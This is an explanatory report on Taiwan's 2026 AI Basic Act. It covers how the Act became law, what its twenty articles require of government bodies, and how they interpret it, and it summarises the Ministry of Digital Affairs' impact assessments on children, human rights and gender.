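# Taiwan's AI Basic Act: what it requires and how it is being carried out

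## What the Act is and how it became law

Taiwan's Artificial Intelligence Basic Act (人工智慧基本法), or AI Basic Act, is a statute of 20 articles that sets principles for the government's dealings with artificial intelligence and assigns tasks to public bodies. These tasks include classifying the risks of AI, writing rules for particular sectors, settling who is liable when a high-risk use causes harm, assessing the government's own systems, and funding research and industry. The Act places almost no direct duties on companies and contains no penalties. Taiwan's parliament passed it on 23 December 2025, and President Lai Ching-te promulgated it on 14 January 2026.

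The Ministry of Digital Affairs has used two English names for the Act. Its *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading* and its *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act* concern the same statute.

### A basic law and the bodies that carry it out

In Taiwan, a basic law is an ordinary statute that sets principles and tasks for one policy field and leaves detailed duties to other laws. In some other countries, such as Germany, the term can mean a constitution. The Central Regulation Standards Act (*中央法規標準法*, 2004), which governs how national laws are made and take effect, has no separate category for basic laws. As with any statute, parliament must pass a basic law and the president must promulgate it. It ranks below the constitution and above ministerial orders. According to *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護*, an article on the Act and intellectual property by Chang Chung-hsin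 (章忠信, 2026), a basic law usually sets the policy, and other statutes in each field must then carry it out.

The Legislative Yuan (立法院) is Taiwan's parliament. The Executive Yuan (行政院) is the cabinet, headed by the premier. In 2025 the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) controlled the cabinet but held a minority of seats in parliament. The opposition Kuomintang (KMT) and Taiwan People's Party (TPP) could therefore together pass clauses that the cabinet did not want, and they did so more than once with this Act.

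The central authority for the Act is the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which handles science policy and research funding. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) writes the framework for classifying AI risks and supplies tools for evaluating AI systems. MODA (數位發展部, 2026) described its remit to parliament as telecommunications, information, cybersecurity, networks and communications. Matters within an existing regulator's field stay with that regulator, such as the health ministry for medicine or the financial regulator for banking. Taiwanese statutes call this regulator the 目的事業主管機關, or sector authority. Chang gives the example of copyright, where the Ministry of Economic Affairs and its Intellectual Property Office must deal with whatever questions AI raises. City and county governments are the local authorities for the Act.

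### Drafting, 2019 to August 2025

The first two bills came from parliament, and neither became law. According to Chang, a group of 21 legislators led by Jason Hsu (許毓仁) proposed a basic act on AI development in May 2019, and the TPP caucus proposed an AI development act in September 2022.

The executive began its own work in 2024. The NSTC consulted industry, agencies and academics, and published a draft on 15 July. The public consultation ran from that day to 13 September, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. The news site BlockTempo reported that the draft had 18 articles and let the Executive Yuan decide when the law would take effect. The law firm Lee and Li's comparison of the two official drafts, *Draft Artificial Intelligence Basic Act Comparison*, lists the seven principles at the centre of the NSTC's text: sustainability, human autonomy, privacy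 and sound data handling, security, openness about how a system reaches its results, fairness and non-discrimination, and accountability. All seven are now in Article 4 of the Act. A private foundation for research on AI law put forward a rival draft. In *人工智慧倫理規範的立法*, Wang Chi-hsuan (王紀軒) compared its ethical principles with the NSTC's and found that both sets differed little from those of the main countries and regions abroad, although he would have worded the articles differently.

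The NSTC sent its draft to the Executive Yuan on 22 October 2024. On 26 February 2025, the Executive Yuan transferred responsibility for the bill from the NSTC to MODA, which would handle the legislative work and later interpret the articles. According to Chang, it did so because AI raises questions of national security and, in high-risk uses, of people's rights, and because MODA was already responsible for risk management and data governance. The ministry started on its risk classification at the same time.

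Legislators moved ahead without waiting for the cabinet. On 16 April 2025 Ko Ju-chun (葛如鈞), a KMT member and then a convener of the Education and Culture Committee, held what he called parliament's first public hearing on an AI basic act. On 14 May, a joint meeting of that committee and the Transportation Committee took up seven legislators' bills. According to the Legislative Yuan's record of the meeting (立法院, *第11屆第3會期教育及文化、交通委員會第1次聯席會議*, 2025), the agenda allowed only questions and answers, and Ko spent much of his five minutes on data. He argued that OpenAI pays hundreds of millions of US dollars a year for content to train its models, far more than research institutes, nonprofits or start-ups can afford, so the state should build its own training database. He also asked for a national strategy committee under the premier, public education in AI, and the use of AI to secure workers' rights.

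The cabinet approved MODA's bill on 28 August 2025. The parliamentary session ended the next day without agreement on the legislators' versions, as Tseng and Cheng note in *Executive Yuan Releases its Version of Draft Artificial Intelligence Basic Act*. The cabinet's text had 17 articles and, like the NSTC's draft, let the Executive Yuan set the start date, according to Lee and Li's *Draft of AI Basic Act Released*.

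Lawyers disagreed somewhat over how far the cabinet bill departed from the earlier draft. K&L Gates' *New Development* (2025) called it a slightly revised version and added that the cabinet planned no new agency. Lee and Li saw a larger change. In their reading, the NSTC draft offered general principles on accountability, whereas the cabinet bill required the government to define liability for high-risk uses and to set up remedies, compensation or insurance. Both descriptions are accurate, because the bill kept the draft's principles but added government duties to act on them.

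### What the legislature changed

By then the cabinet bill and Ko's bill overlapped a good deal. Both covered data sharing, education, international cooperation and labour, and MODA officials had met legislators about their proposals. Chuang and Kuo, in *Taiwan's AI Basic Act passed, but poses further questions about AI regulations*, count as many as 14 alternative versions and list the points in dispute. Most were about organisation: whether new bodies would duplicate old ones, whether the Act would be hard to distinguish from the laws meant to implement it, and whether naming an authority early would limit the government's options. Others were the lack of regulatory impact assessments and whether to penalise developers or users. In committee, MODA and the NSTC advised against certain clauses. Opposition members kept those clauses open for negotiation at the plenary stage, then used their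 majority to pass them.

One such clause named the lead authority. The government's draft had not named one, which Chang describes as normal for a basic law. Six of the legislators' bills, including Ko's, led to the change, and the KMT and TPP voted to give the role to the NSTC. DPP members objected that basic laws traditionally don't name a lead authority, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI Basic Act passed, tries to balance AI promotion with social welfare* (2025). The tradition has exceptions, though. The legislature passed a Youth Basic Act in the same session, and the list of resolutions attached to that law (*制定「青年基本法」通過之附帶決議一覽表*, 2026) mentions the Ministry of Education as its authority.

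The vote divided the work awkwardly. The cabinet had moved full responsibility from the NSTC to MODA in February, but in December parliament returned the lead to the NSTC while leaving risk classification with MODA. The change also affects interpretation. In Tseng and Cheng's summary of the cabinet bill, MODA is the body to consult on how to interpret and apply AI rules until the necessary legislation is in place. Under Article 18 of the final Act, sector authorities consult the NSTC where existing law has a gap. As soon as the Act passed, Chuang and Kuo asked which of the two bodies should manage the subordinate regulations.

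Parliament also overrode the cabinet on the strategy committee, which Ko and another legislator, Hsu Yu-chen (許宇甄), had proposed in their bills. The Executive Yuan had replied in a written report to the May meeting that existing cross-ministry channels could handle a major AI incident, and that its regular coordination meetings on digital law could take up such matters. Those meetings already had four working groups, including one for AI law. Chang expects the new committee to replace part of their work, while critics whom Chuang and Kuo cite fear duplication.

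The first paragraph of Article 11 came from the same two legislators and had no counterpart in the cabinet bill. It directs the government to support AI development and testing, and gives priority to new technology and services where rules conflict, as long as the principles of Article 4 are upheld. Ko's original wording was stronger and required the state to put protecting the provision of new technology and services first, and to amend other laws if necessary. Chang thinks the clause is badly drafted and doubts that it can override more specific statutes such as the Copyright Act.

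There was less to dispute about labour because the cabinet bill already included protection for workers' rights and help for people who lose their jobs to AI. The opening sentence of Article 15, on actively using AI to secure workers' rights, matches what Ko told the committee in May, three months before the cabinet bill appeared.

Two changes in timing matter to anyone who has to carry out the Act. Tseng and Cheng describe the cabinet bill's duty to review existing regulations without mentioning a time limit, while the final text allows two years. Both official drafts let the Executive Yuan choose the start date, but the Act applied from promulgation, so the cabinet could not postpone it. Chang traces several other clauses to their sponsors but names none for either change.

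The Act leaves out some earlier proposals. A bill from Wan Mei-ling (萬美玲) and 17 colleagues listed the protection of intellectual property among the guiding principles, and an amendment from Ko and others also included it, but it is not among the final seven principles. The cabinet bill would have allowed the government to set up standards, verification, traceability or accountability mechanisms so that people could check and control AI decisions. The Act omits that clause, although Article 5 still provides for evaluation tools.

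### The twenty articles

The official text is the Presidential Office's *人工智慧基本法* (總統府, 2026). The table groups the Act's articles by task rather than in numerical order.

| Task | Article | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | 1 | Purpose of the Act; other laws apply where it is silent |
| | 2 | NSTC as central authority, city and county governments locally, sector authorities in their own fields |
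| | 3 | Definition of AI: a system capable of autonomous operation that uses machine learning and algorithms to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions |
| | 4 | Seven principles for the government's promotion of AI |
| Preventing harm | 5 | Government to prevent unlawful harm from AI; warnings on high-risk products; evaluation tools from MODA and other agencies |
| | 14 | Sector authorities to prevent needless collection of personal data and promote privacy by default and by design |
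| | 16 | MODA's risk framework; risk-based rules from sector authorities; help for industries that write their own guidelines |
| | 17 | Liability for high-risk uses, with remedies, compensation or insurance; research exempt until real-world testing or use |
| Putting government in order | 18 | Review of laws and administrative measures, with changes complete within two years |
| | 19 | Risk assessment of the government's own AI use, plus usage rules or internal controls |
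| Steering and money | 6 | Strategy committee under the premier; national AI development guidelines |
| | 9 | Generous budgets within the state's fiscal means |
| | 10 | Subsidies, investment and tax or financial incentives; a public report on results every year |
| Supplying AI development | 8 | Cooperation across fields on talent and technology; infrastructure |
| | 11 | Support for development and testing; priority for new technology where rules conflict; optional test environments |
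| | 12 | International cooperation and joint work with the private sector |
| | 13 | Opening, sharing and reuse of data; better training data that reflects Taiwan's cultures and respects intellectual property |
| People and work | 7 | Education in AI and its ethics, in schools, industry and public agencies |
| | 15 | Workers' rights, the skills gap, and job placement for people whom AI puts out of work |
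| Start | 20 | Application from the day of promulgation |

### The accompanying resolutions

Along with these articles, the Legislative Yuan adopted accompanying resolutions (附帶決議) on 23 December. Such resolutions are requests to the government that are not part of the law's text. The list for the Youth Basic Act shows their usual form. Each entry identifies the related article, the request, the legislators who proposed it and the agencies responsible, often with a deadline of six or nine months.

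One resolution on the AI Basic Act asked MODA to work with the NSTC, the education and health ministries and other agencies on impact assessments, including on human rights, and to publish the results. MODA's human rights report (數位發展部, *AI 應用發展人權影響評估報告*) gives the deadline as three months after the third reading, the final vote in parliament. That vote was on 23 December 2025, so the period began before the president promulgated the Act. The official gazette prints the Act's 20 articles without the resolutions, but MODA publishes both on its page about the Act.

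### The day the Act took effect

After a bill passes its third reading, it goes to the president and the Executive Yuan. Yang Shu-ting (楊舒婷, 2024) explains in *法律經過立法院三讀通過後，就生效了嗎* that the president promulgates it within ten days of receiving it, unless the Executive Yuan asks parliament to reconsider. The Presidential Office's gazette (總統府, 2026) carries the order promulgating the Act, dated 14 January 2026. Premier Cho Jung-tai and Wu Cheng-wen, the minister who heads the NSTC, countersigned the order.

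Under Article 20, the Act applies from the day of its promulgation, which official accounts give as 14 January. MODA's minutes of a meeting on 23 March 2026 (數位發展部, 2026) give that date for both promulgation and application, and Digital Policy Alert also lists the Act as in force from then.

The Act is worded to apply from the day of promulgation, Wednesday 14 January, but it took legal effect on Friday 16 January. Under Article 13 of the Central Regulation Standards Act, a law with this wording takes effect on the third day, counting from the day of promulgation. The Judicial Yuan's Grand Justices, who interpret the constitution and the laws, ruled in Interpretation No. 161 that the day of promulgation counts as the first day (司法院, 1980). In January 2018, Focus Taiwan reported the same interval for the revised Referendum Act, which was promulgated on a Wednesday and took effect that Friday.

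The AI Basic Act therefore had no legal force on 14 and 15 January 2026 and has had it since 16 January. The difference is trivial for most purposes because the Act contains no penalties. But it does affect the two-year limit in Article 18, which runs from the Act's application (施行). An agency could count from 14 January, the date fixed by Article 20, or from 16 January, when the Act gained effect. Since 16 January 2028 is a Sunday, an agency that treats Friday 14 January as its last day loses only the weekend.

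## Who the Act binds, and how strongly

Companies have few duties under the AI Basic Act because its articles are mostly addressed to public bodies. In the official text from the Presidential Office (總統府), the grammatical subject of Articles 4 to 19 is almost always "the government" (政府) or a particular public body, such as MODA or a sector authority. Chang concludes that the Act does not apply to companies or individuals at all. Li and Hsiung, in *AI Watch*, a survey of AI rules from the law firm White & Case, also find no obligations on the private sector.

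One clause, in Article 5, comes close to binding the makers and sellers of AI products. It requires high-risk AI products to carry clear warnings, which in practice the maker or seller would have to print. But the clause does not specify who must do so, and the Act has no penalty for leaving a warning out. A sector authority would have to settle both points.

Legislators could have addressed companies directly, because a basic law can cover private conduct. Under Taiwan's Environmental Basic Act (環境基本法, 2002), citizens, businesses and all levels of government share the duty to protect the environment, and polluters are responsible for the harm they cause.

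The duties on the government also differ in strength, and the verb is usually the best guide. Most clauses use 應, "shall". Article 11 uses 得, "may", for test environments, so a ministry that never sets one up does not violate the Act. Articles 12 and 13 use 應致力, "shall strive", for international cooperation and better training data, while Article 9 limits the duty to fund AI policy to what the state can afford. Only a few duties come with a date or a number. The government has two years to revise its laws, the strategy committee must meet at least once a year, and a public report on results is due every year. An outsider can check whether these duties are met, but it is much harder to establish whether the government has "actively" closed the skills gap, as Article 15 requires.

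### The definition of AI

The table below breaks the Article 3 definition of AI into its parts. Tseng, in *Taiwan's strategic leap into AI*, finds the definition close to the one in the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation. The EU took most of its wording from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which revised its definition in 2023.

| Part of the definition | Taiwan, Article 3 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act |
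|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | A system | A machine-based system | A machine-based system |
| Autonomy | Must be capable of autonomous operation | Varies between systems | Varying levels |
| Adaptation after release | Not mentioned | Varies between systems | Possible, not required |
| What goes in | Input or sensing | Input | Input |
| How outputs arise | By machine learning and algorithms | The system infers how to generate them | The system infers how to generate them |
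| Objectives | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
| Outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions and the like | Same | Same |
| Effects | On physical or virtual environments | Same | Same |

Taiwan's version of the definition lacks the word "machine-based". *文字遊戲*, an anonymous commentary on an earlier draft, points out this gap and asks whether a human brain would count as AI. The final Act keeps the draft's definition word for word. A brain would not count, because the definition also requires machine learning.

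Tseng and Cheng write in *The Artificial Intelligence Basic Act is promulgated and enters into force* that the definition stresses autonomy to separate AI from traditional software. The Act does not specify how much autonomy is enough. But a system can qualify even if a person makes the final decision, because the listed outputs include recommendations, which a person must be free to reject. A model that scores loan applicants for a bank officer is therefore AI under Article 3.

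The phrase "machine learning and algorithms" is harder to interpret, because the "and" (及) could join two requirements or list two techniques, either of which is enough. A benefits office might use software that grants or refuses claims by applying checks that officials wrote themselves, such as an income limit and a minimum period of residence. This software uses algorithms but has learned nothing from data, so it falls outside the Act if both are required. If either is enough, almost any program passes this part of the test, since all software runs on algorithms, and only the requirement of autonomous operation would keep out a spreadsheet. Both readings are flawed because every machine-learning system already uses algorithms. Requiring both makes "algorithms" redundant, while accepting either leaves "machine learning" with almost no purpose.

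EU law avoids the problem by making inference the test. Under Recital 12 of the EU AI Act, a system can infer through machine learning or through approaches based on logic and encoded knowledge. The recital excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The benefits software would probably fall outside both laws. The laws differ on expert systems, such as one that reasons from encoded medical knowledge to a diagnosis that nobody wrote down in advance. Such a system can count as AI in the EU even though it contains no machine learning.

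The more natural reading of Article 3 is the literal one, which excludes purely rule-based systems, including expert systems. An authority that wants to stay close to the EU has some room to argue otherwise, and Tseng and Cheng expect authorities to issue guidance on interpretation. A system that combines machine learning with fixed rules, such as one that applies rules to a learned fraud score, qualifies as a whole. Leaving a system outside the definition frees an agency from duties such as the risk assessment in Article 19. It does not reduce the harm a wrongful refusal does to a claimant, or remove the agency's duties under administrative and data protection law.

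### The seven principles

Article 4 gives each of the seven principles some content:

- Sustainable development and well-being: AI should serve social fairness and environmental sustainability, with education and training to narrow digital divides and help people adapt.
- Human autonomy: AI should support people's autonomy, respect personality rights and cultural values, allow human oversight, and respect the rule of law and democratic values.
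- Privacy protection and data governance: this covers personal data, trade secrets and leaks. It includes data minimisation, which means collecting no more data than a purpose needs, but also the opening and reuse of non-sensitive data.
- Security and safety: development and use should include safeguards against threats and attacks, so that systems are robust.
- Transparency and explainability: AI outputs should carry appropriate disclosure or labels, so that people can assess the risks and understand the effects on their rights and interests.
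- Fairness and non-discrimination: development and use should avoid algorithmic bias as far as possible and should not lead to discriminatory results for particular groups.
- Accountability: those involved should bear the corresponding responsibility, both in internal governance and towards society.

Some of these principles are precise enough to test a system against. An auditor can check whether a person can overrule a model, or whether an agency collected data it did not need. The wording on accountability gives an auditor much less to check. The fairness principle requires avoiding bias only "as far as possible", but its clause on discriminatory results has no such qualification. The transparency principle calls for disclosure or labels on outputs, but it gives nobody a right to have a particular decision explained.

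The cabinet's reasons for its bill, which Chang quotes, explain some of the terms in Article 4. Personality rights include a person's name, likeness and voice. On transparency, the cabinet wanted developers to weigh a system's accuracy against how well users and affected people can understand its decisions. It also wanted developers, deployers and end users each to bear their share of accountability throughout a system's life. Officials can use these reasons to interpret the article, but the reasons are not part of the statute.

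In *The Fundamental Law of Artificial Intelligence is a castle in the air*, the Taiwan Association for Human Rights objected that the 2024 draft allowed the reuse of "non-sensitive" data. It read the term as excluding only special categories such as medical, genetic and criminal records, which would open other personal data to reuse and might conflict with the Personal Data Protection Act. The cabinet's later explanation is more protective because it defines non-sensitive data as neither personal nor confidential.

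The earlier draft, as the anonymous commentary quotes it, required AI research and use in general to follow the principles. Article 4 of the final Act instead requires the government to follow them when it promotes AI research and use, and the Ministry of Digital Affairs describes them in the same way. The final Act also added innovation and national competitiveness to the interests that the government must balance. Because the duty falls on the government, a private hospital that ignores data minimisation does not break Article 4, though it may well break the Personal Data Protection Act. The principles can bind the hospital only through other rules that a sector authority or parliament makes.

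### The harms in Article 5

The first paragraph of Article 5 directs the government to avoid certain harms from AI, including violations of people's life, body, liberty or property, and damage to social order, national security or the environment. It then lists bias, discrimination, false advertising, misleading information and fabrication, and ends with a phrase about circumstances that "violate relevant laws and regulations", in Li and Hsiung's translation.

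That phrase limits the whole paragraph. It sums up the list in the Chinese sentence, so the most natural reading is that a harm counts only if it already breaks some other law. Article 16 supports this reading, since it requires sector authorities to restrict or prohibit such harms "in accordance with" laws and regulations (依法令). If a lending model turns down more applicants from one district than from another, and no current law forbids this, Article 5 gives the financial regulator a reason to look into the model but no power to ban it. Chang classes the Act as soft law because it sets no penalties for such cases.

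### Filling gaps under Article 18

Under the second paragraph of Article 18, a sector authority that consults the NSTC about a gap in existing law must interpret and apply the law in line with the AI Basic Act until new rules exist. Only central authorities have this power, not cities and counties. It covers only gaps, so an authority cannot use it to escape a rule it finds outdated. The power has no end date of its own, so an authority that misses the two-year limit for new rules can keep filling gaps until it makes those rules.

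Ordinary administrative law limits how agencies can fill gaps in the law. Chang points out that under the Administrative Procedure Act, a regulation that binds the public needs authority from a statute and may not go beyond it, while internal administrative rules have no direct effect outside government. A health ministry could therefore use Article 18 to clarify how an existing approval procedure applies to a diagnostic model, but it would need a statute to create a new fine or licence.

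### When laws conflict: Article 11

Article 11 gives priority to new technology when "relevant regulations" conflict with other regulations. Chang quotes the reason both sponsors gave for the clause: AI research inevitably conflicts with traditional law, for instance over training data or liability, and the state should then support the technology.

In an invented case, one health ministry regulation lets hospitals monitor discharged patients at home by "suitable technical means", while another of the same rank requires a nurse to "record" every reading. A hospital wants to use a model that logs the readings itself and alerts a nurse when a pattern looks dangerous. The ministry could apply Article 11 as follows.

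1. Check that the system is AI. The model learned from past readings and produces alerts, so Article 3 covers it.
2. Look for a real conflict. If "record" can include a nurse's confirmation of an automatic entry, both rules can stand and the ministry does not need Article 11. Suppose, however, that the ministry has always insisted on manual entry.
3. Compare the two rules. If manual entry were a requirement in a statute, a regulation could not displace it. If one rule were more specific than the other, the specific rule would normally prevail. In this case the rules have equal rank and neither is more specific.
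4. Apply Article 4. Nurses must be able to overrule the model, the hospital should collect only the readings it needs, and patients should know that AI is involved. The system must also be secure, and somebody must answer for missed alerts. If the alerts work badly for older patients, the priority for new technology falls away.
5. Choose the reading that lets the service go ahead. The ministry interprets "record" to include automatic logging, attaches the safeguards from step 4 as conditions where its powers allow, and writes down its reasons.

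If no rule on recording existed, the law would have a gap rather than a conflict, and the ministry would turn to Article 18.

Lawyers disagree about step 3. MediaLaws' *Taiwan's AI Basic Act* describes Article 11 as a statutory hierarchy that puts innovation first once the Article 4 principles are satisfied. On that view, the ministry could skip the comparison and set aside even a specific statute. The Taiwan Association for Human Rights similarly warned that a clause in the 2024 draft, under which other laws should not hinder new technology, could place the Act above data protection, financial supervision and medical device law.

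Chang doubts the clause because the Central Regulation Standards Act gives special laws priority over general ones and makes no exception for basic laws. He also finds it unclear which regulations are "relevant" and which are "other". On his first point, the Standards Act is itself an ordinary statute, so parliament is free to depart from it in a later one. But one would expect parliament to state such a large change plainly, and it did not enact the stronger wording in Ko's bill. The enacted clause concerns how authorities interpret and apply regulations, which suggests that it is meant for cases where the wording of a regulation leaves room for interpretation. Chang's view is the safer one for officials to follow.

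Even then, a lot depends on Article 4. Chang gives the example of the National Central Library, which by law must let readers consult master's and doctoral theses on its premises, even if an author objects to publication. He would rather believe that the library could not use Article 11 to train a language model on those theses without permission, because this would not satisfy Article 4's principles. He is probably right, but parliament left intellectual property out of the seven principles, so he has to derive its protection from broader terms such as social fairness and personality rights.

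The Environmental Basic Act also has a priority rule, which puts environmental protection first where economic or technological development seriously harms or endangers the environment. An authority dealing with a polluting AI data centre could reconcile the two laws through the sustainability principle in Article 4 of the AI Basic Act, since a project that fails to meet that principle gets no priority under Article 11.

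### What a citizen could do in court

A person harmed by a company's AI would not sue under the AI Basic Act. Li and Hsiung point instead to older laws. For example, the victim of a self-driving car may have a claim against the manufacturer under Article 7 of the Consumer Protection Act, or against the user under Article 184 of the Civil Code. The AI Basic Act is more likely to matter in a case against a public body.

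To have an official decision annulled, a person must show that it may have infringed their own rights or legal interests. The person the decision is addressed to can usually show this easily. Anyone else must show that the rule in question protects an identifiable group of people as well as the public interest, and that they belong to that group.

A dispute over a marble mine shows how a basic law can pass this test. In March 2017 the Ministry of Economic Affairs extended Asia Cement's mining rights in Hualien, on the east coast, by 20 years. The mine was on land reserved for indigenous people, and the company had not gone through the consultation and consent procedure in Article 21 of the Indigenous Peoples Basic Act. Four people who lived within 500 metres of the mining area sued. The Taipei High Administrative Court annulled the extension in 2019, and the Supreme Administrative Court (最高行政法院)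 dismissed the appeal in 2021.

A ministry that wanted to play down the AI Basic Act could use Asia Cement's arguments. The company argued that a basic law only announces policies and needs other statutes to carry it out, and cited four earlier Supreme Administrative Court rulings that said so. It noted that neither the basic law nor the Mining Act set any consequence for skipping the consultation. It also argued that Article 21 protects peoples and tribes rather than individuals. The court disagreed on this last point. It reasoned that Indigenous life and culture depend heavily on the land, so the state must complete the procedure before it decides, and the rule also protects individual members, who could therefore sue.

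Like Article 18 of the AI Basic Act, Article 34 of the Indigenous Peoples Basic Act requires authorities to interpret and apply other laws according to the basic law's principles until those laws are updated. Parliament had not updated the Mining Act, but the lower court applied the consultation duty anyway. A cabinet meeting in November 2016 had concluded that extensions did not need consultation. The court held that this conclusion bound the ministry but not the courts. By the same reasoning, an authority's reading of AI law under Article 18 would not bind the courts.

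In *從原住民諮商同意權到肯認原住民族土地權的新里程碑*, Wu Chin-wen (吳秦雯, 2026) discusses a later case about a waste-treatment project at a cement plant in Hualien. The Supreme Administrative Court again treated consultation as a duty the state owes before it decides. It also found a regulation unlawful for confining indigenous traditional territory to public land, a limit the basic law does not contain. In principle, a court could likewise reject a sector authority's AI rule that narrowed a provision of the AI Basic Act.

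The comparison is limited, however, because Article 21 of the Indigenous Peoples Basic Act covers a defined group and requires a definite step before certain projects, and the constitution expressly protects indigenous peoples. Most of the AI Basic Act has nothing similar. Article 14 perhaps comes closest, since it directs sector authorities to prevent needless collection of personal data in order to protect the rights and interests of the people concerned. Article 15 also covers an identifiable group, workers who lose their jobs to AI, but MediaLaws concludes that its duties do not give individuals enforceable claims.

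Article 19 could help someone who already has a decision to challenge. If an agency refuses a benefit with the help of an AI system whose risks it never assessed, the claimant can contest the refusal and argue that the missing assessment makes it unlawful. A court might agree, as with the missing consultation, or it might treat the assessment as an internal matter for the agency. Even if the claimant wins, the only result may be a new decision. In the mining case, the lower court left the company's application pending and expected the ministry to have the missing procedure completed. A person who complains only that a ministry missed the January 2028 deadline has a weaker case, because no decision has affected them.

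Scholarship on the constitution supports this clause-by-clause approach, though only by analogy. In *基本國策之規範效力及其對社會正義之影響*, Lin Ming-hsin (林明昕, 2016) found that the constitution's clauses on basic national policy bind the state. People once regarded these clauses as mere guidelines. He also found that whether a clause gives individuals rights has to be decided case by case.

### The dispute over enforceability

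The Judicial Reform Foundation, a rights group, criticised the bill in *Is Anyone There?* in late 2025, while the parties were still negotiating over it. The foundation wanted clear bans on certain uses of AI, and rights to be informed, to receive an explanation of automated decisions and to opt out of them. It also called for equality, effective remedies and participation in policymaking. The final Act grants none of these as individual rights. The foundation counts four rights in the Education Basic Act and two in the Indigenous Peoples Basic Act, according to MediaLaws.

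Chang agrees that the lack of rights is the Act's main omission, and considers it a worse flaw than the lack of penalties. Only an authority can impose a penalty, and it may choose not to, whereas a person with a right can go to court without waiting for the authority. Fines would also be little use against the government, which bears most of the Act's duties.

MediaLaws also notes that the Act creates no independent supervisor. The NSTC is the lead agency for the Act but also funds AI research, and the premier convenes the strategy committee. Both bodies are part of the government whose conduct the Act governs. A separate data protection commission could oversee part of the field. Parliament amended the data protection law in late 2025 to provide for one, but MediaLaws reported in the first half of 2026 that the government had not yet formally set it up.

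The government argues that principles have to come first. When it announced the Act's passage, the Ministry of Digital Affairs described it as a legal foundation for innovation and safe use, on which later rules can build. Ko, the KMT sponsor, stressed that Taiwan urgently needed legal frameworks to deal with the industry's systemic problems, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan passes first AI Basic Law to regulate technology* (2025). A general law was also easier to pass than a strict one. According to MediaLaws, a 2022 proposal for a digital services law, modelled closely on the EU's, met strong opposition on free speech grounds and never became law. MediaLaws adds that Taiwan's government has long worked closely with industry to promote exports, and that the country's position in semiconductors gives it a strategic reason to welcome AI companies.

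These points explain why Taiwan began with principles, and sector authorities may write better rules than parliament could have written for every field at once. But as MediaLaws observes, the government can offer subsidies and tax incentives immediately through existing channels, while protection against high-risk uses must wait for rules it has not yet written. Taiwan also had a nearby alternative in South Korea's AI law, passed in December 2024, which combines extensive support for the industry with criteria for high-impact AI and administrative penalties.

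## Checking the effects on children, human rights, gender equality and privacy

The resolution accompanying the Act, rather than the Act itself, set the first deadline. It gave MODA and the other agencies until 23 March 2026 to publish impact assessments covering human rights, children and gender equality. It also suggested a standing mechanism for repeating such assessments.

MODA (數位發展部) wrote separate reports on children and young people, human rights and gender, but prepared them together, using the same questionnaire and timetable.

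### How MODA ran the assessments

Ministries checked the questionnaire in mid-January 2026 and suggested experts from their own fields. Three ministers without portfolio, who coordinate policy across the cabinet, opened the work on 23 January. Respondents had from 27 January to 13 February to fill in the questionnaire. MODA held its expert consultation on 9 February, before the scores were complete, and officials drafted the reports between 23 and 26 February.

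MODA consulted about 30 experts and received 38 usable questionnaires. The respondents worked in law, child welfare, gender equality, information technology and industry, and some of them answered for government agencies. The guests on 9 February differed by subject:

- For children, MODA invited people from medicine, education, social welfare and civil groups.
- For human rights, it invited academics, legal practitioners, civic groups and rights organisations. The National Human Rights Commission, which belongs to the Control Yuan, the state's watchdog branch, also sent representatives.
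- For gender, it invited academics, legal practitioners, social workers and gender groups, along with the cabinet's Department of Gender Equality.

The questionnaire started from 18 types of risk: eight flaws in the technology, five kinds of use or misuse, and five effects on society and the environment. The risk framework of July 2026 has 20 types. MODA turned every type except intellectual property into three scenarios, one for each report. Intellectual property had a single scenario for all three reports, which makes 52 scenarios in total. For the loss of human autonomy, the children's scenario was a school or parent who relies on AI without independent judgement, for instance to grade work. The gender scenario was a company that filters job applications with no human review, and the human rights scenario was a government or company that decides on benefits, credit or account suspensions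 with no human review.

Respondents rated each scenario's likelihood in Taiwan and the severity of its harm, both from 1 to 5. MODA averaged each set of ratings and multiplied the two averages, so scores can range from 1 to 25. For example, deepfakes that target children had an average likelihood of 4.40 and an average severity of 4.23, which gives 18.62 before rounding. The form also asked for real cases, gaps in the law, groups at particular risk and possible remedies.

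The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA, 數位發展部) sent the reports to the cabinet on 13 March, ten days before the deadline. It is less clear when they were published. The timetable in the reports gives 20 March, while *AI Impact Assessment*, the ministry's web page about the exercise, gives Sunday 22 March. But minutes of MODA's gender equality group show that on Monday 23 March officials still described publication on the website as a future step, and the group asked them to carry it out. Publication on 22 or 23 March would have met the deadline.

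### What the experts ranked highest

The table gives the five highest scores in each report.

| Rank | Children | Human rights | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deepfake impersonation or sexual blackmail: 18.62 | Easier cyberattacks: 19.11 | Deepfakes: 19.52 |
| 2 | Content pushed by algorithms: 18.06 | Illegal or harmful content: 18.96 | AI messages for harassment and fraud: 18.06 |
| 3 | Unsuitable AI content: 17.22 | Deepfakes: 18.60 | Content related to gender violence: 18.02 |
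| 4 | Phishing messages: 16.61 | Wrong or invented information: 18.37 | Products released too early: 15.80 |
| 5 | Manipulative or deceptive AI: 16.33 | Reliance on AI without checking: 17.36 | Collection of private data about gender: 15.29 |

Deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or voices) ranked in the top three in every report. In the children's report, MODA describes cases of people using "undressing" functions on pictures of classmates and spreading the results online. It also warns that fraudsters can clone a relative's voice. In the gender report, deepfakes had the highest likelihood score of the 18 scenarios, at 4.58, and the main concern was intimate images made without consent.

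Scenarios from the use and misuse group filled eight of the nine top-three places. Much of this conduct is already illegal. MODA notes that parliament amended four laws in 2023, including the Criminal Code, to deal with digital sexual violence, and that the amended laws provide for reporting and removing sexual images altered with AI. For such harms, enforcement and quick removal probably matter more than new AI rules.

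The exception was the algorithms that choose what children see on video and social platforms. Experts gave this the highest likelihood rating in the children's report, 4.56, but disagreed about how much harm it does. They suggested that platforms could turn off behaviour-based recommendations by default on minors' accounts.

Some lower-ranked scenarios have better evidence. Children's reliance on chatbots ranked seventh, at 15.58, but MODA cites a 2025 survey by the Child Welfare League Foundation of troubled teenagers who had sought help. Of these, 46.5% tended to express their feelings to generative AI, while 41.1% went to school counsellors and 30.4% to mental health professionals. Experts doubted that chatbots respond properly to a child at risk of suicide. Others thought a chatbot could give some initial relief to children who find social contact hard.

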